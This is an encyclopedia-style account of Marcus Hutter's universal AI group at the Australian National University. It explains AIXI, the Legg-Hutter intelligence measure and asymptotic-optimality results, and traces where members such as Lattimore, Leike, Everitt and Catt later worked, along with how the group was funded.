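# The Australian National University universal AI group and where its graduates went

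## The Canberra group and the theory of AIXI

Universal artificial intelligence (universal AI) is a mathematical theory of agents that learn to act well in any environment that a computer could in principle simulate. Its central idea is AIXI, an idealized agent that assigns some probability to every computable explanation of its experience, favours simpler explanations, and takes the action with the highest expected reward. Marcus Hutter, a German computer scientist who began as a physicist, introduced AIXI in 2000. From 2006 he led a small group working on the theory at the Australian National University (ANU) in Canberra. Several of his students and co-authors went on to DeepMind, the London AI laboratory.

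Hutter writes in *Research Projects of Marcus Hutter* that he has pursued two goals since his youth, a physical theory of everything and artificial intelligence. He received a master's degree in computer science from the Technical University of Munich in 1992 and a doctorate in theoretical particle physics from LMU Munich in 1995. According to the Lifeboat Foundation's *Professor Marcus Hutter*, he was a software developer and project leader from 1996 to 2000 at BrainLAB, a medical technology company, where his work included surgical navigation and radiotherapy planning. His first AIXI paper, *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*, dates from April 2000 and lists a Munich street address but no institution. Later that year he joined Jürgen Schmidhuber's group at IDSIA, an AI institute in southern Switzerland. He stayed for six years and expanded the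 paper into a 300-page book, *Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2005).

In 2006 Hutter became an associate professor at ANU and a senior researcher at NICTA, Australia's national centre for information technology research; he moved to DeepMind in 2019. When he came to Canberra, he believed that nobody had properly defined the AI problem. He argued that unlimited computing power would make perfect chess trivial but not driving a car, because no one has written down exactly what problem the driver is solving. AIXI was his proposed definition. Researchers still had to work out in what sense AIXI is optimal, how it behaves in particular kinds of environment, how far ahead it should plan, and how to scale it down into something that runs. Hutter offered small cash prizes for some of the open questions, including 100 to 500 euros for bounds on AIXI's performance after a finite time. Universal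 AI was one of several lines of work around him. *PhD positions in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (Hutter, 2009), a scholarship advertisement he placed with his colleague Wray Buntine, listed topics ranging from reinforcement learning and information theory to computer vision and document analysis.

### Histories, policies and value

The theory starts with an agent that interacts with its environment in cycles. In each cycle, the agent sends an action, and the environment returns an observation and a reward. The observation might be a camera image. The reward is a number, and nonzero rewards can be rare. For example, a chess-playing agent might get 1 for a win and 0 at every other moment.

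In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), Hutter and Shane Legg, his doctoral student at IDSIA, use reward to set an agent's goals. An agent with one built-in goal would be too narrow, and nobody can explain a new goal to an agent that has no language. Dog trainers have the same difficulty and solve it with treats. The agent's goal is always to collect reward, and whoever designs the environment decides what earns it.

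In their small example, the environment tosses two 50-cent coins each cycle and the agent guesses whether 0, 1 or 2 will land heads. A right guess earns both coins, worth one dollar, and a wrong guess earns nothing. With fair coins the best plan is to guess 1 every time, which wins half the time. If the coins strongly favour heads, 2 becomes the better guess, but the agent can only discover this from its record of past cycles.

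That record is the history, the sequence of all past actions, observations and rewards:

$$h = a_1 o_1 r_1 \, a_2 o_2 r_2 \ldots a_{k-1} o_{k-1} r_{k-1}$$

A policy, written $\pi$, is a rule that gives the agent's next action, or probabilities over actions, for every possible history. In the coin game, "always guess 1" is a policy, and so is "count the heads so far and switch if they look biased". An environment, written $\mu$ or $\nu$, gives the probability of each observation and reward for every history and next action.

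To compare policies, one has to decide how much later rewards count. Suppose one agent finds a reward of 0.9 per cycle immediately and sticks with it, while another explores for 80 cycles at an average of 0.2 and then earns 1.0 per cycle for good. After 100 cycles the first agent leads by 90 to 36. After 1,000 cycles the second leads by 936 to 900. The usual way to settle such cases is discounting, which multiplies a reward $i$ cycles ahead by $\gamma^i$ for some number $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. The value of a policy in an environment is then its expected discounted reward,

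$$V^\pi_\mu = \frac{1}{\Gamma}\,\mathbf{E}\left[\sum_{i=1}^{\infty} \gamma^i r_i\right], \qquad \Gamma = \sum_{i=1}^{\infty} \gamma^i ,$$

where dividing by $\Gamma$ keeps the value on the same scale as a single reward. With $\gamma = 0.95$ the agent looks about 20 cycles ahead, since the effective horizon is $1/(1-\gamma)$, and the quick starter wins by 0.90 to 0.21. With $\gamma = 0.999$ the horizon is 1,000 cycles and the explorer wins by 0.94 to 0.90.

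Value can also be defined partway through a run. $V^\pi_\mu(h)$ is the expected discounted reward of policy $\pi$ from history $h$ onward, and $V^*_\mu(h)$ is the highest such value any policy can achieve. A policy is optimal for $\mu$ if its value equals $V^*_\mu(h)$ after every history $h$.

### The universal prior and the decision rule

Decision theory already covers the case where the agent knows its environment and only has to plan to find the optimal policy. Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of AI, had covered the case where it only has to predict a sequence and never act. In 1964 he published a method for predicting any sequence that comes from a computable source. Hutter combined the two theories in AIXI, which uses a version of Solomonoff's probabilities where decision theory needs the true ones.

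Solomonoff's method rests on two old maxims, which Hutter's Canberra course slides, *Universal Artificial Intelligence*, trace to Epicurus and Ockham. Epicurus advised keeping every theory that fits the observations, and Ockham advised preferring the simplest. Legg and Hutter illustrate Ockham's maxim with the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8. Almost everyone continues it with 10, but the polynomial $2k^4 - 20k^3 + 70k^2 - 98k + 48$ fits the same four numbers and gives 58 next, so the preference for 10 must come from something other than the data.

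To measure simplicity, the theory uses programs. The Kolmogorov complexity $K(\nu)$ of an environment is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it, on some fixed universal Turing machine (an idealized general-purpose computer). A trillion zeros in a row have low complexity, because a short loop prints them; a long string of coin tosses almost always has high complexity. The universal prior gives each environment the starting weight

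$$w_\nu = 2^{-K(\nu)} ,$$

so every extra bit of program halves the weight. The environments need not be deterministic. A fair coin's next toss is unpredictable, but a short program can compute the probabilities, and that is enough to include it.

The Bayesian mixture $\xi$ is the weighted sum of all these environments' predictions. If $\nu(h)$ stands for the probability that $\nu$ gives to the observations and rewards in $h$, when the agent takes the actions in $h$, then

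$$\xi(h) = \sum_\nu w_\nu\, \nu(h), \qquad w_\nu(h) = \frac{w_\nu\, \nu(h)}{\xi(h)} .$$

The second formula is Bayes' rule. It increases the weight of environments that predicted the history well and permanently excludes any that gave it probability zero. The mixture has to be so broad because, as Jan Leike and Hutter note in *On the Computability of AIXI* (2015), Bayesian agents typically work well only if the true environment is among their hypotheses.

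AIXI is the optimal policy for $\xi$. In the simplest version, which replaces discounting with a fixed lifetime of $m$ cycles, Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, writes the whole agent in one line:

$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k} \sum_{o_k r_k} \cdots \max_{a_m} \sum_{o_m r_m} \left[ r_k + \cdots + r_m \right] \sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_1 \ldots a_m)\,=\,o_1 r_1 \ldots o_m r_m} 2^{-\ell(q)}$$

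The formula is easiest to read from the right. $U$ is the universal Turing machine, $q$ is a program and $\ell(q)$ is its length in bits. The last sum adds up the weights of all programs that produce exactly these observations and rewards when given the actions. Each $q$ is deterministic, but noisy environments can be represented as mixtures of deterministic ones. The square bracket is the reward still to come. The alternating sums and maxima form a planning tree that alternates between averaging over what the environment might return and choosing the best action, until the end of the agent's life. Chess programs use a similar tree, with the opponent's best reply in place of the average.

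For example, suppose there are only two environments. A has a 3-bit program and gives a reward of 1 for "left" and 0 for "right". B has a 5-bit program and does the reverse. Their weights are $2^{-3} = 1/8$ and $2^{-5} = 1/32$, which normalize to 0.8 and 0.2. Going left has an expected reward of 0.8 and going right 0.2, so the agent goes left. If it gets no reward, which is impossible in A, then A's weight falls to zero, and the agent has identified the environment as B after one cycle and goes right from then on.

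In that example, the agent learns which environment it is in whichever action it takes. Suppose instead that "left" gives a reward of 0.5 in both environments, while "right" gives 1 in B and nothing in A. Going left is then safe but teaches the agent nothing. If its lifetime is one cycle, the agent expects 0.5 from left and 0.2 from right, so it goes left. Over ten cycles, always going left brings 5. Trying right first brings 10 with probability 0.2, and with probability 0.8 it brings nothing once and then 0.5 nine times, for an average of 5.6. So the agent tries right, as it would for any lifetime above four cycles. AIXI has no separate instruction to explore. It explores only when its current weights imply that doing so will increase its expected total reward.

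This makes the starting weights important, and they depend on which universal Turing machine one picks. Switching machines changes every $K$ by at most a fixed number of bits, but that change can still matter. Leike's Canberra thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), includes a symbol for a "bad" universal Turing machine, and *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) recounts that some choices of prior keep AIXI from ever settling into optimal behaviour.

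No computer can run AIXI. Proving that a program is the shortest one for some output requires ruling out every shorter program, and some of those never finish. No general method can distinguish a program that never finishes from one that is merely slow, so no algorithm can compute $K$. Even a machine that had the weights would still have to search the planning tree. With two actions and two possible responses per cycle, looking 20 cycles ahead means considering about a trillion sequences.

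Hutter acknowledged this from the start. *Towards a Universal Theory of Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Probability* (Hutter, 2000) also constructs a computable variant, AIXI*tl*, which does better than any other agent with time limit $t$ and space limit $l$. But its own computing time is of the order $t \cdot 2^l$, and for $l = 100$ the second factor is about $10^{30}$. Hutter has since described AIXI as more a formal definition than an algorithm, and as a gold standard for practical programs to approach.

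### The Legg-Hutter score

The same ingredients give a measure of intelligence. Legg and Hutter collected informal definitions from psychologists and AI researchers and boiled them down to one sentence: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." They then replaced each part with mathematics:

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V^\pi_\mu$$

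Here $E$ is the set of computable environments, the value $V^\pi_\mu$ is how well the agent $\pi$ achieves its goals in environment $\mu$, and the universal prior combines the results into a single number. Legg and Hutter did not want an adjustable discount rate $\gamma$ in their definition of intelligence, so they dropped it and admitted only environments whose total reward never exceeds 1.

In the two-environment world of the first example, with one cycle to play, an agent that goes left scores 1/8, one that goes right scores 1/32, and one that tosses a coin scores 5/64. AIXI goes left, so it gets the highest score. No agent can score higher than AIXI in general, because the score is defined with the same environment weights that AIXI uses.

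Deep Blue, IBM's world-class chess machine, scores very low because chess is one fairly complex environment among infinitely many, and Deep Blue can do nothing in the others. It scores lower than a crude learner that keeps a table of which action has brought reward after which observation. Legg and Hutter did not guess how humans would score. They suspected that much of the brain is specialized for the human senses, and that some learning algorithms might do comparatively well.

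The weights depend on an environment's complexity, not its difficulty. A very complex environment can still give full reward whatever the agent does. Legg and Hutter chose complexity because they wanted to reward good reasoning, which sometimes leads to a bad outcome. They imagine a man who lays out twenty $10 notes and asks of each one, "Yes or No?" Yes wins the note and No forfeits it. By the thirteenth note any sensible player says Yes, but this time the man shoots whoever says Yes. A player not intelligent enough to spot the pattern might survive, but surviving that way would not show intelligence.

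*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging intelligence by decisions across many environments but rejects Occam's razor as a reason to give simpler environments more weight. Legg and Hutter's partial answer is that no one can spread equal weight over infinitely many environments, so any such score must favour some of them. This does not show that it should favour the simpler ones. They also argue that IQ tests reward the simplest pattern, but that will only persuade someone who already trusts IQ tests on this point.

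The score is also no easier to compute than AIXI. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, observe that one can only approach it in the limit, so it is awkward as a practical test. Today it serves mostly as a theoretical ceiling. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) treats AIXI as the upper bound on intelligence by this measure, and adds that brute-force approximations would need very rapidly growing computing power for steady gains in the score.

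### Histories instead of states

AIXI is a reinforcement learning agent, meaning that it learns from rewards. Unlike AIXI, most reinforcement learning theory assumes that the world is a Markov decision process, a set of states in which the current state contains everything relevant to what happens next. If there are few states and the agent can see which one it is in, learning is manageable. The agent returns to each state many times, tries the different actions there and averages the results. Hutter notes that efficient algorithms exist for this case and that engineers put a lot of skill into making real problems fit it.

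In universal AI the only state is the whole history, which grows with every cycle, so the agent is never in the same state twice. It therefore can't learn in the usual way, by averaging over repeated visits to a state. It has to learn by adjusting the weights of its hypotheses about the environment.

Legg and Hutter describe a simple environment that shows the difference. The agent gets a reward whenever its action differs from its previous one, and it observes nothing else. The best policy is to alternate "up" and "down". A learner that treats the current observation as the state can't find this policy, because the observation is always the same and each action seems to earn a reward only sometimes. Adding the previous action to the state would fix this case, but the new learner would fail on a slightly longer pattern. AIXI doesn't need this change, because a short program describes the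 alternating rule, so the rule has a high weight from the beginning.

Proofs are much harder without the Markov property. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) says that it is then difficult to guarantee that an agent converges to good behaviour, or even that it is optimal in any objective sense. One obstacle is that mistakes can be permanent. Hutter's slides mention a "Heaven and Hell" environment, in which the first action sends the agent either to a place with full reward forever or to one with none. Even a very intelligent agent cannot know beforehand which action is right, and it cannot try again, as it could after a wrong turn in an ordinary maze.

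## Who belonged to the group and where they went

Only a handful of people worked on this theory in Canberra at any one time. Hutter's *Complete SiteMap of Marcus Hutter' HomePage* lists the jobs he had filled up to 2009, and only three date from 2006 or later: a PhD student in 2006, a postdoc in 2007 and another in 2009. The group had no settled name. *AIXIJS*, a master's thesis by Aslanides (2016), calls it the Intelligent Agents research group, while the Australian National University's course page *Advanced Topics in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) calls it the "Intelligent Agents Team".

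Theses are the best evidence of who belonged, since they usually name a supervisor. Affiliation lines on papers are the next best, because they show where someone was working at the time of publication or when they did the research. Acknowledgements show who knew whom, but don't establish membership. It seems reasonable to call someone a member if they took a degree or held a research post under Hutter at ANU, and a collaborator if they wrote papers with the group while based elsewhere.

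### Doctorates

Seven people finished ANU doctorates in the group. Tor Lattimore, who finished in 2013, asked in *Theory of general reinforcement learning* how large a class of environments can be before learning becomes impossible, setting aside how much computation the learning would take. Phuong Nguyen and Mayank Daswani worked on a more practical offshoot called feature reinforcement learning, in which the agent tries to compress its long history into a small set of states. Nguyen built and analysed such agents in *Feature reinforcement learning agents* around 2013, and Daswani extended them to larger environments about two years later in *Generic Reinforcement Learning Beyond Small MDPs*.

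Jan Leike submitted *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* in November 2016. Tom Everitt's *Towards Safe Artificial General Intelligence* followed in 2018. Majeed's *Abstractions of General Reinforcement Learning* (2021) returned to the problem of compressing histories. The last of the seven, Catt's *On the Foundations of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2022), ranges from computer-checked proofs about Kolmogorov complexity to an agent that asks a human mentor for advice.

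David Quarel would be an eighth, but he was still working on his ANU doctorate when the 2024 textbook on universal AI came out. *BibTeX of Marcus Hutter* lists him and Elliot Catt as Hutter's co-authors on the book.

### Researchers and other students

Peter Sunehag was a researcher in the group, not a student. *Feature Reinforcement Learning* lists ANU's Research School of Computer Science as the address for Daswani, Sunehag and Hutter.

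John Aslanides received a Master of Computing (Advanced) in October 2016, after eight months of research. Hutter was one of his two supervisors. Aslanides writes that they did not collaborate directly, but mentions asking Hutter questions at group meetings. He learned the subject largely from his other supervisor, Leike, another of the group's students. Leike had already left for the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at Oxford University that studied large-scale risks to humanity, and he got up early for Skype calls with Canberra.

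Aslanides shared the work with a lab partner, Jarryd Martin, and joked that he would miss him once Martin was running DeepMind. He also thanks Suraj Narayanan, Tom Everitt, Boris Repasky, Manlio Valenti, Sean Lamont and Sultan Javed, all colleagues in the group. Leike's thesis, dated a month later, has a longer list of fellow students that includes Aslanides, Martin, Everitt and "Sultan Javed". Sultan Javed is Sultan Javed Majeed, and the 2017 course page lists him as the tutor under his full name. A membership list compiled from acknowledgements and theses could easily count him twice.

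Leike's list also includes two students who were around the group but did not take a doctorate in it. Daniel Filan proofread parts of the thesis, and Buck Shlegeris was a friend. Both later worked on AI safety in California. Michael Cohen was closer to the group. He studied at ANU and wrote papers with Hutter and Catt, two of which became chapters of Catt's thesis.

### Three people who did not study in Canberra

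Shane Legg was Hutter's doctoral student, but he submitted his thesis, *Machine Super Intelligence* (Legg, 2008), to the University of Lugano, which accepted it on 17 June 2008. He is the easiest person to mistake for an ANU graduate because the thesis's front pages give Hutter's affiliation as ANU. Legg did essentially all of the research at IDSIA, the Swiss institute where Hutter had worked, with funding from the Swiss National Science Foundation. Legg mentions four years at IDSIA, and Hutter moved to Canberra in 2006, so Hutter must have supervised roughly the second half from Australia.

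Joel Veness was also Hutter's student, but at the University of New South Wales in Sydney, where he received his doctorate in 2011. Hutter's entry in the Mathematics Genealogy Project, a public database of doctoral advisers, correctly includes Veness but lists no other students. It omits Legg and all seven people with ANU doctorates.

Laurent Orseau, a French researcher, was a very productive collaborator of Hutter's but never his student. He had known Hutter's circle for years, and Legg thanked him as early as 2008. *Reinforcement Learning*, Auer, Hutter and Orseau's report of a seminar held in Germany in August 2013, lists his institution as AgroParisTech, a Paris university for the life sciences and agriculture.

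### What an affiliation line can and can't date

A paper from June 2016 shows how much these lines can mislead. *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (Leike, Lattimore and colleagues, 2016) studies an agent that repeatedly draws one environment at random from its current beliefs and acts for a while as if that environment were the true one. Of the paper's four authors, Leike and Hutter are at ANU, Lattimore is at the University of Alberta in Canada, and Orseau is at Google DeepMind.

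The paper lists authors from Canberra and two outside institutions, but Lattimore, one of the outside authors, was a Canberra graduate. Orseau, the only author then at DeepMind, was also the only one who had never studied or worked in Hutter's group. Anyone using the paper's affiliations in 2016 to count Canberra graduates at DeepMind would therefore have counted only Orseau, who was not one. By the end of 2019, all four authors had joined DeepMind.

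The lines still help narrow down dates. Orseau moved from Paris to DeepMind between August 2013 and June 2016. Leike was at ANU in June 2016 and, according to Aslanides, at Oxford by October. His November thesis lists only ANU because he earned the degree there.

The date of Everitt's move is less clear. *The Alignment Problem for History-Based Bayesian Reinforcement Learners* (Everitt and Hutter, 2018), a draft dated 27 April, lists him at both DeepMind and ANU, but *AGI Safety Literature Review* (Everitt, Lea and Hutter, 2018), a survey, lists him only at ANU. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2020) still lists Hutter at ANU, although he had moved to London the year before. Hutter also gave three affiliations at once in February 2012: ANU, NICTA and ETH Zürich. An affiliation line is therefore decent evidence that someone had joined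 the listed institution, but poor evidence that they had not yet joined another.

### The moves

Legg co-founded DeepMind in London with Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman in 2010, two years after his doctorate and about three years before Lattimore's. Google bought the company in 2014. Veness and Sunehag were there by 2015 and Orseau by 2016. Lattimore arrived in 2017, and Leike was there by that year. Aslanides and Everitt had joined by 2018, Hutter joined in 2019, and Catt was publishing with DeepMind's researchers by 2023.

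Leike left DeepMind in January 2021 to lead alignment work at OpenAI, which aims to make AI systems do what their developents intend. In July 2023 he became co-leader of OpenAI's new Superalignment team with Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist. In May 2024 he resigned and joined Anthropic. Everitt remained at DeepMind. According to the Future of Humanity Institute, he and Ryan Carey, a researcher at the institute, founded a working group in late 2020 to study AI systems' incentives with causal models. Legg, Hutter's student from Lugano, and Everitt, one of his later students from Canberra, co-wrote one of the working group's first papers in London.

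Others went to universities and AI safety nonprofits. Cohen was at Oxford by early 2020 and later became a postdoc at the University of California, Berkeley. ML Anthology's *Hutter, Marcus* shows that he was still writing with Hutter in 2025, and by then also with Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, two of the best-known researchers in AI. Filan did a doctorate at Berkeley and started AXRP, a podcast of long interviews about AI safety research. Shlegeris worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley nonprofit concerned with dangers from advanced AI, and then helped found Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, which he now runs.

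In the table, a dash marks an unknown later post.

| Name | Tie to the group | Thesis subject and year | Later posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tor Lattimore | ANU doctorate | Limits of learning in general environments, 2013 | University of Alberta (by 2016); Indiana University; DeepMind (from 2017) |
| Phuong Nguyen | ANU doctorate | Feature reinforcement learning, about 2013 | – |
| Mayank Daswani | ANU doctorate | Feature reinforcement learning in larger environments, about 2015 | – |
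| Jan Leike | ANU doctorate | Optimality and computability of universal agents, 2016 | Future of Humanity Institute (2016); DeepMind (by 2017); OpenAI (2021–24); Anthropic (from May 2024) |
| Tom Everitt | ANU doctorate | Safety of general AI, 2018 | DeepMind (from 2018) |
| Sultan Javed Majeed | ANU doctorate | Compressing histories and actions, 2021 | – |
| Elliot Catt | ANU doctorate | Foundations of universal AI, 2022 | DeepMind (by 2023) |
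| David Quarel | ANU doctoral student | Unfinished in 2024 | Co-author of the 2024 textbook |
| Peter Sunehag | Researcher at ANU | None at ANU | DeepMind (by 2015) |
| John Aslanides | ANU master's degree | Software demonstration of universal agents, 2016 | DeepMind (by 2018) |
| Michael Cohen | Student at ANU | No doctorate at ANU | Oxford (by 2020); Berkeley |
| Jarryd Martin | Student at ANU | No doctorate at ANU | – |
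| Daniel Filan | Student around the group | No doctorate at ANU | Doctorate at Berkeley; AXRP podcast |
| Buck Shlegeris | Student around the group | No doctorate at ANU | MIRI; Redwood Research (from 2021) |
| Shane Legg | Hutter's student in Switzerland | Machine super intelligence, Lugano, 2008 | Co-founder of DeepMind (2010) |
| Joel Veness | Hutter's student in Sydney | Doctorate at New South Wales, 2011 | DeepMind (by 2015) |
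| Laurent Orseau | Collaborator | None under Hutter | AgroParisTech (2013); DeepMind (by 2016) |

### Lattimore and bandits

Lattimore went to DeepMind, but not to work on universal AI. He has worked mostly on multi-armed bandits since his thesis, moving from nearly the largest classes of environments anyone can define to one of the smallest.

A bandit problem is like a row of slot machines with unknown payout rates. In each round the learner plays one machine and sees only what that machine pays. Nothing the learner does changes the machines, so the long histories that make universal AI so difficult matter here only as a record of payouts, and no mistake is permanent. A learner that wastes its first hundred rounds on a bad machine can still switch to another, whereas in the Heaven and Hell environment a single wrong action was enough to lose everything. The remaining difficulty is exploration,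 which means deciding how often to try a machine that looks worse, in case its low payouts were just bad luck.

With so much taken away, the theory can give fairly precise answers. The usual measure is regret, the expected reward that the learner gives up by not playing the best machine from the beginning. For $K$ machines and $T$ rounds, there is a floor that every algorithm hits in the worst case:

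$$\text{regret} \;\geq\; c\,\sqrt{K\,T}$$

for some constant $c$. Suppose there are 10 machines that pay between 0 and 1 per round. Ignoring the constant, over 100,000 rounds the floor is $\sqrt{1{,}000{,}000} = 1{,}000$, or 0.01 per round. Over 10 million rounds it is 10,000, which is only 0.001 per round. The total loss keeps growing, but the loss per round shrinks towards zero, and the formula shows how quickly this can happen.

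Universal AI can rarely offer anything like this. Leike and colleagues prove that their agent eventually does well, but not how long it takes, and they think that concrete rates are probably impossible for classes of environments as large as theirs. Lattimore's own thesis has similar limits. Some of its results show that learning is impossible, and the positive ones require the class of environments to be not too large. Given these limits, it is understandable to look for a class small enough to permit sharp results.

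The change was also more gradual than a list of employers suggests. While still in Canberra, Lattimore and Hutter had worked on ordinary Markov decision processes, where the agent can see which state it is in. Leike's thesis describes their 2012 bound on the number of serious mistakes a learner makes in this setting as the best known at the time. The method in the 2016 paper began as a bandit method, which William Thompson proposed in 1933. Other researchers had already suggested it for general environments, and the four authors proved guarantees for it there under much broader conditions. At Alberta, Lattimore worked with Csaba Szepesvári, an expert on bandits and reinforcement learning who also hosted Leike there for three months. Lattimore and Szepesvári later wrote *Bandit Algorithms* (2020), a standard textbook.

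### Counting the graduates

At least four of the seven people who finished ANU doctorates went to DeepMind: Lattimore, Leike, Everitt and Catt. Leike and Everitt joined its safety team. Two other former members, Sunehag and Aslanides, also went to DeepMind, as did Hutter, bringing the total to seven. This count excludes Legg, Veness and Orseau, who were all at DeepMind before any of the four doctoral graduates.

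Four out of seven is a high share, but the group is so small that one more move to DeepMind would raise it from 57% to 71%, and this report has no information on the later careers of Nguyen, Daswani and Majeed. A looser definition of the group would probably also include Matthew Aitchison, whom Majeed thanks as a friend. Aitchison wrote a paper on video-game benchmarks with Hutter and Penny Sweetser, and by 2024 he had co-authored several papers with Hutter's DeepMind colleagues.

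A bigger problem is that there is nothing to compare the share with. DeepMind was hiring reinforcement learning researchers from all over the world, and people in Canberra were trained in reinforcement learning. Tom Schaul, Daan Wierstra and Alex Graves, whom Legg thanks in his thesis, were all at IDSIA and later joined DeepMind, and none of them studied in Canberra. Showing that Hutter's group was special would require figures for other reinforcement learning groups of a similar size from the same years.

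The count also doesn't separate what the group taught people from the interests they arrived with. Leike wrote in 2016 that serious researchers had avoided talking about human-level AI for decades, and noted that DeepMind's motto was to "solve intelligence". A student who wanted to work on general AI around 2012 had few places to go. They might well have chosen Canberra and then DeepMind for the same reason, and perhaps would have ended up at DeepMind even without the group.

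DeepMind researchers supervised most of Catt's doctoral work, although his degree is from ANU. He began in July 2018, about a year before Hutter left. His supervisors were Hutter and Veness, and he also credits Orseau with guidance. All three were at DeepMind from 2019 on. Hutter had similarly supervised Legg from another continent. Because the influence between the group and DeepMind ran in both directions, it would be odd to treat Catt's later job there simply as DeepMind hiring from an outside group.

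### Funding, and Canberra after 2019

The money came mostly from public sources. The Australian Research Council (ARC), the government body that funds basic research, paid for at least two projects. The university's record for Hutter (2012), a survey of the first decade of universal AI, lists the first grant, DP0988049. Catt's thesis lists the second, DP150104590, as do the entries for a 2023 conference paper and the 2024 textbook in Hutter's bibliography. The first two digits after "DP" give the year a grant begins, so these began in 2009 and 2015. Work supported by the second grant was still being published in 2024, five years after Hutter joined DeepMind.

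Students often had their own funding. Leike had ANU scholarships, while Majeed had money from the ARC and the Islamic Development Bank, a development lender based in Saudi Arabia. Organizations concerned with AI risk paid for some workshops and travel. MIRI funded research workshops that Leike ran, and both MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute helped pay for his travel. The Future of Life Institute, another nonprofit in this field, sent Aslanides to a week-long workshop in Berkeley, and Everitt emailed to introduce him to acquaintances in the area. Google DeepMind, which later employed Leike, also contributed to his travel while he was a student, though this is weak evidence of any influence on the research.

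Hiring ended slightly before Hutter left. *HomePage of Marcus Hutter* has a 2018 news item saying that PhD scholarships and a postdoc position were "postponed", and the next item, from 2019, announces his move to London. *Available Jobs and Student Projects* still describes scholarships of around $30,000 a year and asks applicants for student projects to have taken at least five courses in pure mathematics, but a note at the top says that he can't hire anyone and can co-supervise new PhD students only in exceptional circumstances.

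Hutter kept some ties to ANU. In 2026 he is a Senior Staff Researcher at DeepMind and an Honorary Professor at ANU, although his page in dblp, a computer science bibliography, lists ANU only as a former affiliation. Majeed and Catt both finished their doctorates after he had left. Some work on AIXI has also continued at ANU under other people. Kee Siong Ng, a computer scientist there who had worked with Hutter and Veness on an early practical version of AIXI, published a paper on AIXI agents with Samuel Yang-Zhao and Hutter in 2024.

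## Theorems on whether a universal agent learns to act well

Hutter defined AIXI as the agent that does best on average over all computable environments. But an agent acts in only one environment. From about 2010 the group tried to find out whether AIXI eventually does well in whichever environment it is in, and it turned out that it does not always do so.

Hutter proved that AIXI learns to predict the results of its own behaviour. In every computable environment, its estimate of how much reward its policy will earn converges to the true value. But AIXI may not learn what would happen if it acted differently, just as someone who eats at the same restaurant every night may never learn that the one next door is better.

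### Strong and weak asymptotic optimality

Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, gave the question a precise form. Let $h_t$ be the history before step $t$ and $\mu$ the true environment. A policy $\pi$ is strongly asymptotically optimal for a class of environments if, whichever member of the class is the true one,

$$V^*_\mu(h_t) - V^\pi_\mu(h_t) \;\to\; 0$$

as $t$ grows. It is weakly asymptotically optimal if only the average of this gap has to vanish:

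$$\frac{1}{t}\sum_{k=1}^{t}\left[V^*_\mu(h_k) - V^\pi_\mu(h_k)\right] \;\to\; 0 .$$

An agent that blunders at steps 10, 100, 1,000 and so on forever makes only six blunders in its first million steps. Such an agent can satisfy the weak version but not the strong one.

Both versions compare the agent with the best that any policy could do from the agent's current position. An agent that has chosen hell in the Heaven and Hell environment therefore counts as optimal, since no policy could do better from there. Lattimore and Hutter disliked this but thought it was unavoidable for any learner in a world where some mistakes are permanent.

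They then proved that no deterministic policy can be strongly asymptotically optimal for all computable environments. Suppose "up" always gives a reward of 1/2 in one environment and "down" gives nothing. A strongly optimal policy may still choose "down" now and then, but it must eventually stop making long unbroken runs of it, because starting such a run lowers its value by a fixed amount. Let $T$ be the step after which it never makes a long run again. A second environment is the same until $T$, but a long run of "down" after $T$ unlocks a reward of 1 for every further "down". The policy never makes that run, so it receives the same rewards in both environments and its value stays at 1/2 or less. Always choosing "down" would be worth at least 3/4, so the gap never falls below 1/4.

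The weak version is possible only under certain conditions. The policy can't be both computable and deterministic, because for any such policy there is an environment that calculates its next action and gives a reward of 1 only for other actions, so the policy never receives any reward. Discounting also matters. If the agent's horizon grows in proportion to its age, it has to explore for periods about as long as its life so far, and exploration can't shrink to a negligible share of its time.

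With ordinary geometric discounting, Lattimore and Hutter did construct a weakly optimal policy. It uses a list of all deterministic computable environments and normally acts as if the first one that fits its history were true. At step $k$, with probability $1/k$, it starts a burst of random actions lasting $\log k$ steps. This adds up to roughly a hundred random actions over the first million steps, so exploration barely affects average performance. Exploration also never ends, so if a better plan exists, the agent will eventually find it by chance. The policy isn't computable, because no algorithm can find the first environment on the list that fits.

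### Why AIXI stops exploring

Hutter had conjectured that AIXI was weakly asymptotically optimal. Orseau disproved this in 2010, and *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* contains a short version of the proof. In one environment, the agent gets a reward of 1/2 per step for staying put. It can also walk down a corridor that gives no reward and leads back to where it started. The corridor gets longer over time, so a trip begun at step $t$ has a value of at most $1/t$.

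If AIXI kept making these trips forever, the value it expects when it sets off would have to approach zero, because it predicts its own rewards correctly in the long run. But the weight it gives the true environment, where staying put is worth 1/2, never falls below its starting weight. If that starting weight is 0.01, AIXI can always expect at least 0.005 from its best plan, so it won't set off on a trip from which it expects less. It therefore stops making trips at some point. If the environment is changed so that after this point the corridor leads to a reward of 1 forever, AIXI never finds out, and from then on it falls short of the best attainable value by 1/2. Orseau called this the "good enough effect".

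Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) give a numerical example in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*. A safe action always gives a reward of 0.5. A risky action gives 0 before an unknown step and 1 from that step on. The agent starts with a probability of 1/2 that the risky action never gives a reward, 1/4 that it does so from the beginning, and the remaining 1/4 spread over all later starting times. The discount rate is 0.9. At the outset, trying the risky action once is worth 0.5875 and always playing safe is worth 0.5, so the agent should explore. But if it tries the risky action at step 100 and gets nothing, the probability that the action never gives a reward becomes 102/103, and another try is worth at most 0.455. The agent plays safe, learns nothing from doing so, and faces the same calculation at every later step. If the risky action starts giving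 rewards at step 500, the agent misses half of the available reward from then on.

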